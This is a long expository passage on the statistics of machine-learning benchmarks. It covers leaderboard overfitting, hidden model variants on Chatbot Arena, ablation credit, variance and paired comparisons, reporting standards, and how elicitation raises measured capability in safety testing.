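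With a step of one point and a displayed best error rate of 30%, submissions with error rates of 29.4% and 45% both get the answer "30%", while one with 28.7% gets "29%". The participant therefore can't learn from the small differences between submissions that the attack relies on.

The guarantee concerns the gap between the displayed best and the lowest true error rate of any submission so far. With a suitable step size, this gap is very likely to be no more than a constant times

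(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears in the error bound only inside a logarithm, so even a huge number adds little to the error. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with √(k/n). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √((log k)/n).

The proof counts the different histories of feedback a participant could receive. Error rates lie between 0 and 1 and each new best is lower by at least about η, so the displayed error rate can change only about 1/η times. A list of when it changed and to what value describes the whole history. There are few enough such histories that one can apply the formula for models fixed in advance to every model the participant might submit under any of them.

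The guarantee is loose for competitions of ordinary size. With 4,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the exact bound is about 22 percentage points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of step. The Ladder did much better in practice. When Blum and Hardt tested it on 4,000 hidden labels with an adapted version of the attack, the bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of many random lists.

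For that experiment they used a version that sets its own step size. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each question, calculates the standard error of the difference, and displays the new score only if the improvement is larger than that standard error. If the two submissions disagree on 200 of 4,000 questions, the new one needs about 14 more correct answers than the previous best.

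They also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition about predicting the quality of photographs. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system, apart from a few statistically insignificant swaps among the top ten. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm to a normal competition, but not that it would have prevented overfitting.

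A participant with several accounts can get around the restriction on feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so someone with ten accounts could force the organiser to collect about ten times as many questions for the same accuracy. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the algorithm for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that the organiser doesn't need to know who owns which account.

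### New test sets for old image benchmarks

Developers had been testing image classifiers on the same public images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked how much of the progress was real. They built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, taking new images from the original sources and following the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they modelled the new set on the validation set because most papers had used it to develop and compare models. Accuracies on the new ImageNet set were 11 to 14 points lower, but the ranking of the models barely changed.

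A fall in accuracy can have several causes. Let A be a model's true accuracy on the population behind the old test set, and A′ its true accuracy on the population behind the new one. Then

old score − new score = (old score − A) + (A − A′) + (A′ − new score).

The first bracket includes any adaptive overfitting. A − A′ is the effect of harder images, and the last bracket is luck in drawing the new images. With 10,000 images, that luck is very unlikely to exceed one point, so it can't explain an 11-point fall.

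Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of harder images. Developers had tuned the newer models on the same images for longer, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Benchmark | Model | Old images | New images | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (weakest) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
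| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet (best) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

Models that scored higher on the old images lost less accuracy on the new ones. Each extra point on the old images came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

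Some of that pattern comes from measuring in percentage points. When images get slightly harder, a model at 85% tends to lose more points than one at 98% because more of its correct answers were borderline. Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model of difficulty in which the more natural comparison is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), which converts accuracy to standard deviations on the normal curve. On that scale, the best and the weakest CIFAR-10 models in the table both fell by 0.45. The best ImageNet model fell by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31, a difference equivalent to about 1.5 percentage points at the best model's accuracy. The difference could come from mild overfitting or from the new images varying more in difficulty, but it is small compared with the best model's 26-point lead over AlexNet on the old images.

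The team built three versions of the new ImageNet test set to find out how much the choice of images matters. Paid workers had picked, from grids of candidate images, those that showed a given object. In the version used above, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the old images. In a version with easier images, the share was 85% and accuracy was 3.2 points lower. In the easiest version, the share was 93% and accuracy was 2.1 points higher.

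Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how people select images. But this doesn't explain the 11.8-point fall, because the version with that fall was the closest match to the old images in how often workers picked them. On average, 71% of workers picked each old image. Recht and colleagues also accept that overfitting could have raised every model's old score by the same amount. Their comparison of older and newer models would not show this.

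### Overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle's private scores allow a cleaner test of overfitting, because the public and private questions usually come from a random split of the same data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. If participants had overfitted the public questions, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

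In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points and about as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger differences, and all five had something unusual about their data. One did not split its data randomly. Another had about 4,000 test examples, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples.

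Overfitting should be worst among the leaders, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top tenth of submissions. The public scores in this group were about one point too high in a competition to predict which insurance policy a customer would buy, which had 24,532 submissions, and about one point too low in a competition to recognise spoken words.

Roelofs and colleagues did find signs of overfitting with a stricter test. For each submission, they calculated how likely a random split of the questions was to produce a gap as large as the observed one. Unusually large gaps were more common than chance would predict in most of the biggest competitions, and most common among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of questions, even a tiny gap is statistically significant.

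Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect. Researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder, by ignoring small changes in the score and building only on clear improvements. Or the submitted models may be too similar for selecting among them to have much effect. On CIFAR-10, many of the neural networks made the same mistakes, so their scores differed less by chance. Neither explanation has more support in the data.

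Roelofs and colleagues question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their data can't show whether it does, because Kaggle's limits applied throughout. Participants also knew the private score would decide the prize, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the public one.

These results are more reassuring for large test sets than for small ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, and RTE and AIME both have far fewer.

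### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can raise its score on Chatbot Arena, which has no fixed test set to overfit, by testing many variants of a model there in private and releasing the one that scores best. Singh and colleagues repeatedly sampled votes on the site between January and March 2025 and identified 10 anonymous variants from Google, 7 from Amazon and 27 from Meta, which was preparing to release Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for models that read images. Meta then released one model publicly, and it entered the leaderboard in second place.

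The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The site converts the strengths to a scale like the one for chess ratings. On the usual version of that scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 17-point lead means winning about 52%.

Singh and colleagues simulated a developer who tests several variants with an average score of 1200 and keeps the best. They estimated a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for 10. The two figures can't come from the same set-up. If the variants' scores are normally distributed, a 50-point gain from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants, and a 100-point gain from 10 implies about 65.

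They also ran a trial on the real site. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers that they were the same. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

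### The operators' reply and the 2026 policy

The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. They were right, since the 95% intervals extended about 21 points either side of each score, making the 17-point gap only 1.1 times its standard error. But the complaint still stands, because a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is about 2.2 times its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

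Arena also objected to the simulation in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. It points out that the result depends entirely on how much the variants are assumed to differ, and that the simulation mixes real differences with noise. Arena considers helping a developer find a better model part of a benchmark's job. It estimated the effect of noise alone at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

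A rough calculation supports that estimate. Between evenly matched models, 3,000 votes give a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high. If real variants differ as much as the 50-point simulation implies, with a standard deviation of 27 points, this noise accounts for only about a twentieth of the variance in their scores, so most of the 50 points would remain when new visitors vote on the model.

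So the two sides are largely describing different things. A developer who tests 20 variants may well release a model that Arena's voters prefer, and that model would deserve its higher rank. But the developer would also have an advantage over a rival with equally good methods who tested only one variant, much as a method with a large tuning budget has an advantage over one with a small budget. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Arena says its policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit variants if there is capacity, and that it helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

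Arena also defends itself by saying that it publishes scores only for publicly available models and keeps collecting votes after release. The new votes are free of selection bias, but the bias in the score lasts longer if Arena pools them with the old ones. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the same pool, about 6.6 points of the error remain. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove the bias immediately but widen the confidence interval.

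The rules have become somewhat stricter. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (May 2025) marked a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and removed the mark after 2,000 new votes. Under the policy that Arena (2026) updated on 30 April, every model that went through anonymous testing starts with a "preliminary" score, however many variants the developer tried. The mark stays until the model has "enough fresh votes", which the policy doesn't quantify.

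Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. They can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but Arena finishes testing a public model and publishes its score whatever the result. The policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants they tried.

### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers who don't know the number of variants can't correct a score for it. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants it would take before a published lead was no longer convincing evidence that the developer had beaten a given rival.

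The answer depends on how similar the variants are. Fine-tuned versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors in two variants' scores. The error for variant v, measured in standard deviations, is then

√ρ · F + √(1 − ρ) · εᵥ,

where F is luck that all the variants share and εᵥ is luck that belongs to one of them. Picking the best variant can exploit only the second part. The best of 27 independent variants scores about 2.0 standard deviations too high on average. With a correlation of 0.56 this falls to 1.3, and with 0.9 to 0.6. If the variants were identical in every answer, testing 27 of them would be no different from testing one.

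To decide whether a lead is convincing, Yang and Chen divide it by its standard error and ask how often the best of k variants would lead by that much if none were really better than the rival. If the k comparisons were independent, the lead would need to exceed the value c for which

Φ(c)ᵏ = 0.95.

This requires a lead of 1.64 standard errors for one variant and 2.89 for 27 independent ones. For correlated variants, they average over the shared luck, which lowers the required lead. In their scenarios, 27 correlated variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, which is 2.32 to 2.78 standard errors. If the standard error of a lead on a benchmark is one point, a developer who might have tested 27 similar variants would need a lead of roughly 2.3 to 2.8 points, instead of the 1.64 required for a single variant.

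Yang and Chen present the result for each published lead as a sensitivity curve. The horizontal axis shows the lowest correlation the reader is willing to assume between any two hidden variants, and the height shows the largest number of hidden variants with which the lead is still convincing. A height of 17 at a correlation of 0.56 means the lead is still convincing with 17 hidden variants if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but not with 27. The curve doesn't show how many variants the developer tested. The reader has to use the lowest correlation in the family because a single unusual variant gives the developer another chance at a lucky score, even if all the others are near-copies.

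That correlation is easy to overestimate. Yang and Chen fine-tuned several versions of the model Qwen2.5 and tested them on 14,042 MMLU questions and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Across all the questions, the correlation between versions was 0.90. But the leaderboard they studied ranks models by a plain average across benchmarks, so GSM8K counts as much as MMLU even though it is smaller and noisier. GSM8K contributed 91% of the variance in the average, and the versions' scores were much less correlated on it. The correlation between their average scores was only 0.46, so picking the best version inflates the score more than twice as much as it would at 0.90. The figure also depends on what counts as a new test. It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen simulated a different choice of MMLU subjects instead of different questions.

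They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models whose weights anyone can download. For 395 models on six benchmarks, they calculated each model's lead over the one ranked just below it. Of these 394 leads, 391 were too small to be convincing even if every developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

This finding means that hidden testing is a secondary problem for most of the ranking, because the order of neighbours was already close to arbitrary. The leaderboard may still separate models near the top from those near the bottom, since gaps between neighbours are bound to be small when many models have similar scores.

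The few leads that pass the ordinary significance test can fail once hidden testing is taken into account. The top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors would still pass after a correction for about 11 independent variants. To pass with 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates. The third-ranked model's lead fails with three variants. On a later version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors passed under every correction, including one that assumes nothing about how similar the 27 variants are.

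All these calculations assume that the developer chose the variants before seeing any scores. They don't apply when a developer uses each score to design the next variant, which is how adaptive overfitting arises. In that case, a lead on the old questions needs to be confirmed on new ones.

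## Designing a fair comparison between two methods

Each practice described so far has its own safeguard. Researchers give the baseline the same further training ("Further training on the benchmark's own data"), number of models and attempts ("Ensembles and repeated sampling") and tuning budget ("Hyperparameter search and under-tuned baselines") as the new method, and they fix the seeds in advance ("Picking the best random seed"). Researchers who follow all these rules can still credit a gain to the wrong component, or run too few tests to detect the gain.

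### Choosing the claim

The researcher first decides whether the claim is about particular trained models, training recipes, or the scores two methods can reach with a given tuning budget. A claim about trained models requires repeating only the test, a claim about recipes requires repeating the training too, and a claim about methods under a tuning budget requires repeating the whole hyperparameter search.

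Everything else should then match, including the training data, the pre-trained starting point, the prompts and the scoring software. Sometimes this isn't possible. For example, if a new architecture takes twice as long per training step, researchers can match the number of steps or the total computation, but not both, and should report which one they matched.

### Which ingredient deserves the credit

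In a hypothetical comparison, a baseline scores 70% and a new system scores 76%. The new system adds a new output layer, further pre-training on the benchmark's text, and labelled data from a related task. To find out where the six points came from, the researcher trains a model with each combination of these additions.

| Added to the baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 |
| Output layer | 71 |
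| Further pre-training | 74 |
| Related task | 74 |
| Output layer and further pre-training | 75 |
| Output layer and related task | 75 |
| Further pre-training and related task | 75 |
| All three | 76 |

The usual ablation removes one ingredient at a time from the full system. Here each removal lowers the score by one point, so the ingredients look equally unimportant and together account for only three of the six points. The ablation misses the other three because further pre-training and the related task mostly teach the model the same things, so when one is removed, the other makes up for most of the loss.

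Adding the ingredients one by one accounts for all six points, but some of the shares depend on the order. Further pre-training adds four points if it comes before the related task and one point if it comes after, so a paper could present either ingredient as the main source of the gain while reporting only correct numbers. The output layer adds one point in every order.

Ingredients that work only in combination cause the opposite problem. If a larger network and a lower learning rate together add six points but neither helps alone, removing either one loses all six. Adding up the losses from the ablation then credits the two changes with twelve points, twice their actual gain.

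The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, removes the dependence on order by averaging over every order. With m ingredients, the credit for ingredient i is

(1/m!) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all m! orders, S is the set of ingredients that come before i in that order, and v is the accuracy with a given set. In the example, the output layer gets 1 point and the other two get 2.5 each.

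Similar interactions occur in practice. *Concorde* (2025), which concerns the speed of computer processors, describes a case where shrinking the load queue before the caches made the load queue change look harmless and the cache change look responsible for almost the whole slowdown. Reversing the order gave a different answer. In *ModelLens* (2026), a system for choosing among AI models, removing features one at a time hid an overlap between a model's name and its written description, which Shapley averaging revealed. *HyperSHAP* (2025) applies Shapley averaging to hyperparameters.

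Three ingredients have 8 possible combinations and ten have 1,024, and each combination should ideally be run with several seeds and its own tuning. If a reduced version reuses settings tuned for the full system, the missing ingredient can look more valuable than it is. The Shapley value can also be the wrong number for a practical decision. Someone who already has the related task's data would gain one point from further pre-training, not the Shapley value of 2.5. A researcher whose claim is about the output layer needs only two comparisons, 71 against 70 and 76 against 75, and the layer adds one point in both.

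### Where the variation comes from

A one-point difference is weak evidence if scores vary by a point for other reasons. They can vary with the test questions, the random seed, the split between training and test data, the outcome of the hyperparameter search, and the answers a language model happens to sample.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured several sources of variation on five tasks, including BERT on RTE and an image classifier on CIFAR-10. They varied one source at a time over 200 runs, and repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times with each of three search methods. Redrawing the data split caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the split. Repeating the search also caused less than half as much, on average. On the three classification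 tasks, the spread between splits was close to √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard deviation expected from testing on n random examples at accuracy p. Most of the effect of the split therefore came from which examples happened to be in the test set.

Researchers at the time usually changed only the seed, which left other sources of random variation fixed. If several runs share a test set or a set of hyperparameters, their scores are correlated, and averaging them removes only part of the noise. With a correlation of 0.5, an average over 100 runs is only about as precise as an average over two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found that changing only the initial weights worked best on RTE, but even there, averaging many runs was no more precise than averaging two fully independent ones.

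Varying everything except the hyperparameters between runs worked much better. Depending on the task, it was equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent runs. Doing 100 runs this way took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when the team repeated the hyperparameter search for every run.

### Splitting the data repeatedly

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much precision a researcher gains by redrawing the data split, retraining and averaging the scores. On tissue scans and Yelp reviews, 20 splits could give as much precision as a single test set about 11 times larger. In simulations, the equivalent gain for some simpler methods was only about fourfold.

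The gain depends on whether models trained on different splits make the same mistakes. To measure this, the researcher takes the examples that two splits both held out, calculates the correlation between the two models' errors on them, and multiplies it by the share of the data used for testing. If the result is ω, then K splits are worth a test set larger by a factor of roughly

K / (1 + (K − 1)ω).

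Suppose each random split holds out a fifth of the data for testing, and let ω be the correlation between scores from different splits. If the models trained on different splits make identical errors, ω is 0.2, and averaging over 20 splits gives the precision of a test set 4.2 times as large. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, ω is 0.05, and 20 splits give the precision of a test set 10.3 times as large. A researcher can estimate ω after three splits and stop there if it is high.

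Repeated splits can also reveal occasional failures. With 3,000 training reviews from Yelp, XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, was usually more accurate than BERT but sometimes failed badly. BERT therefore had a slightly higher average accuracy, even though it won only 24% of the comparisons that used a single split. Averaging over 20 splits raised BERT's share of wins to 56%, which is still close to chance.

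Which model is better depends on the claim being tested. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest judging a method by how often it beats the other in paired runs, with a threshold of 75%. XLM-RoBERTa nearly meets that threshold, even though its average score is lower. It would suit someone who can spot a failed run and start again, while BERT would be safer for someone who retrains automatically.

Repeated splitting isn't possible when a benchmark's organisers keep the test answers secret. Its error bars are also hard to calculate, because the splits overlap. Eve and colleagues found that significance tests within a single set of splits often missed real differences, and that adding splits didn't help.

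### Several answers to each question

For a released language model, the remaining variation comes mainly from the questions and the sampled answers. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give a formula that separates the two. Let μ be the model's average chance of answering a question correctly, and σ² the variance of that chance between questions. With n questions and k answers to each, the variance of the score is

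(μ − μ² − σ²)/(nk) + σ²/n.

Extra answers reduce only the first term. The second depends on the number of questions.

Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from four models. On GSM8K, the best and worst single-answer runs of Ministral 8B were 3.1 points apart, about what the formula predicts for 50 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 18.6 points, but the formula again predicts about 3. Something besides independent sampling must have differed between those runs.

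Evaluators can remove the randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word, but this may change the score. On MuSR, a reasoning test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% that way and 29.0% on average with sampling. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model solved about 80% of the problems either every time or never, so repetition had little noise to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Treating the five answers to each problem as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent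 models in the ranking were too close to separate. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs, enough to measure the noise, and using the rest of the budget for more problems.

If another model grades the answers, scores also vary with the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored this variation were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in two applications.

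### Comparing models on the same questions

Researchers can compare two models more precisely by giving both the same questions. Suppose both models answer 1,000 questions. Only model A is right on 60 of them, and only model B is right on 40. On the other 900, both are right or both are wrong, so A leads by (60 − 40)/1,000, or 2.0 points.

The standard error comes from scoring each question 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right and 0 otherwise. These scores have a variance of 0.1 − 0.02² = 0.0996, so the standard error of their average is √(0.0996/1,000), or 1.0 point. If the models had answered separate sets of 1,000 questions with about 80% accuracy, the standard error would have been √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.8 points. Separate sets would need about 3,200 questions for each model to match the precision of the paired comparison.

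Even so, the result is borderline. A's lead is 2.0 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. But 100 tosses of a fair coin would split 60–40 or more unevenly 5.7% of the time, so the lead is not quite significant in an exact test at the 5% level.

The test was also rather small. If d is the true difference and V the variance of the question-by-question differences, Miller's formula for an 80% chance of detecting d at the 5% level is

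n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V/d².

With V = 0.1 and d = 0.02, this gives about 2,000 questions. With only 1,000 questions, a researcher would miss a true two-point advantage about half the time.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to that of one model's own score, which would be 1.3 points in this example. Real models therefore tend to disagree somewhat more than A and B do. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the smallest significant difference was typically 11 points with separate samples and 8 with pairing. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per question reduced it to between 2 and 4 points.

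Repeated answers can help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from them, but they measured the uncertainty in a single model's score, which comes mostly from differences in question difficulty. Pairing cancels much of that uncertainty, so sampling noise makes up a larger share of what remains. For their median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for a single score by 14%. If a rival's chances of success had a correlation of 0.8 with that model's across the questions, unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for the difference by about 39%.

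Temperature also affects the amount of noise. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3, which makes answers fairly consistent. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the questions contributed more noise than the sampled answers at a temperature of 0.2, but less at 0.8.

### How many training runs

A comparison of recipes also has to allow for differences between training runs. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two averages of k runs has a standard error of s√(2/k). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the 5% level, d has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for k gives

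k = 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16(s/d)².

Detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between seeds takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting half that difference takes about 64. For a difference of twice the standard deviation, the formula gives four runs, but six is safer because so few runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Test scores for BERT-large on MRPC had a standard deviation of 2.24 points between seeds, so confirming a one-point improvement there would take about 80 runs of each method.

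Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per method, which gives a 95% chance of detecting a method that beats the other 75% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, such a method is better by about 0.95s, and the formula above gives 18 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it. In their simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about three-quarters of improvements at least that large.

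Using the same data splits and seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed. But if every run uses the same test questions, more runs won't remove the uncertainty that comes from which questions happened to be in the test. That uncertainty has to be added separately.

### When retraining costs too much

Developers won't train a frontier model 16 times to compare two methods, but they can make a narrower claim. They can train one model with each method, ask both models the same questions several times, and show which model is better. That is enough for someone choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show that the method caused the difference, because another training run with either method might have turned out differently.

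They can also repeat only the stages that need less compute, such as fine-tuning from one pre-trained model, but the measured variation then leaves out variation from pre-training. They can also run the full comparison on smaller models, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. In the optimiser experiments described earlier, Muon's speed-up shrank as the models grew. Results at several sizes are better evidence because they at least show the direction of the trend.

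Developers can reduce noise without extra training by averaging results over checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights saved during training. Wang describes two training runs that started from the same model and were tested repeatedly on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher at every step, but every test used the same problems, so the consistent lead could have come from problems that happened to favour that run. A paired comparison of single checkpoints gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. This is good evidence that one run was better, but a new seed could still change the result.

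### What to disclose

Readers can check or redo a comparison only if its authors publish more than two averages.

| What to publish | What it allows readers to do |
|---|---|
| Each model's result on every question | Calculate paired differences and group related questions |
| The score and seed of every run, including failures | See the spread and check for selection |
| All training data, including data from other tasks | Give the baseline the same data |
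| Search ranges and the number of configurations tried | Compare tuning budgets |
| Prompts, software versions, attempts per question and how the final answer was chosen | Rerun the test |

The question-level results are especially useful because two averages are not enough to calculate a paired standard error. *evalci* (2026) introduces a Python library that calculates it from a table of such results, and notes that most evaluations still come without error bars. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) reported that papers rarely gave more than one number per benchmark.

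Conferences already request some of this information through checklists. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist includes the range of hyperparameters considered, the number of training and evaluation runs, and a measure of variation. The Association for Computational Linguistics asks authors whether a result is the maximum or mean of several runs, or comes from a single run. It also publishes completed checklists, such as the one for the conference version of *Beyond the Singular* (2026).

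Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that current checklists help others repeat an experiment but don't check whether the results justify the claim. At major AI conferences, often more than 30% of abstracts mention "state of the art". Oh examined ten public leaderboards that average over several tasks, comparing up to 20 top models on each. A lead counted as fragile if it failed at least one of three tests:

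- The average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead across tasks.
- The leader wins more than 60% of the tasks.
- Reversing the order would require removing more than 20% of the tasks.

The share of fragile comparisons ranged from 39% on a version of MMLU to 75% on a time-series forecasting benchmark. Switching the forecasting benchmark from squared to absolute errors lowered its share to 62%, with the same models and datasets.

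A fragile lead can still be real, because a model may lose most tasks narrowly and win a few by a wide margin. That is fine for someone who cares about the average. The three tests also ignore noise within each task's score, so a lead that passes them could still be due to luck. Even so, they show that a higher average is often weak evidence that a model is better in general. Oh recommends more literal wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with the share of tasks won and the size of the lead.

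Even a carefully reported comparison is unreliable if the test is faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, describes how OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because some of its tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI told developers to use SWE-Bench Pro instead, but five months later it found that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public portion were broken and withdrew that recommendation too. By then, the top score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

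Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard come with an audit trail. It would record how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, any requirements that the tests check but the task descriptions omit, the checks for leaked answers, and the remaining uncertainty. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also report a score for those alone. Companies would have to meet the same standard for the internal benchmarks they quote at product launches.

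OpenAI didn't publish its verdict on each task in Pro. If it had, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could have recalculated the score on the sound tasks and checked whether the ranking changed. The proposed trail mainly covers the quality of the test, so to compare methods fairly, a leaderboard would also have to list the number of runs and discarded variants behind each entry.

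## When the highest attainable score is the right one

A fair comparison between two methods gives both the same number of attempts and usually reports averages. Someone who tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack instead wants to know what a determined attacker could get it to do. The attacker can write better instructions, connect the model to software tools, fine-tune it if they have its weights, and try again after a failure. A single attempt with a default prompt may therefore understate the danger.

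Elicitation is evaluators' term for bringing out a model's full ability after training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2025, lists the main techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. Many of these techniques inflate leaderboard comparisons, but in a safety test the points they add belong in the result.

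### How much elicitation adds

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed post-training enhancements and sorted them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding (programs that organise a model's reasoning or let it act as an agent), ways of choosing among several solutions, and better fine-tuning data. The original papers used different benchmarks, so Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain.

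1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same computation, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 candidate solutions to each GSM8K problem, and a second model graded them and submitted the one it rated highest. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much computation to train, so adding the grader raised the score more than that increase in training computation did. Training the grader took about 0.05% of the original training computation, but answering each question took about 200 times as much computation as it did without the grader.

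Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning for them typically used less than 1% of the computation of the original training. These figures are old and rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on one paper for each enhancement, whose authors may have picked flattering benchmarks. The measured gain also becomes extremely large when extra training computation barely helps. For one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting, a simple formula gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of the formula's results implausible.

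METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measured the effect of elicitation. It tested agents built on GPT-4 on 195 tasks that it had not used to develop them. The raw pre-trained model succeeded 5% of the time. With nearly the same simple scaffold, the version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions succeeded 30% of the time. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had another model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant.

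That is only weak reassurance for a safety tester. Each score had a margin of error of six points, so if the two errors were independent, the true gain could have been from zero to about 16 points. METR also had no direct access to the weights, and it expected "substantial headroom to remain". It is clearer that testing only the raw model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could do. A poor scaffold can also hide ability. With the same model, two open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent.

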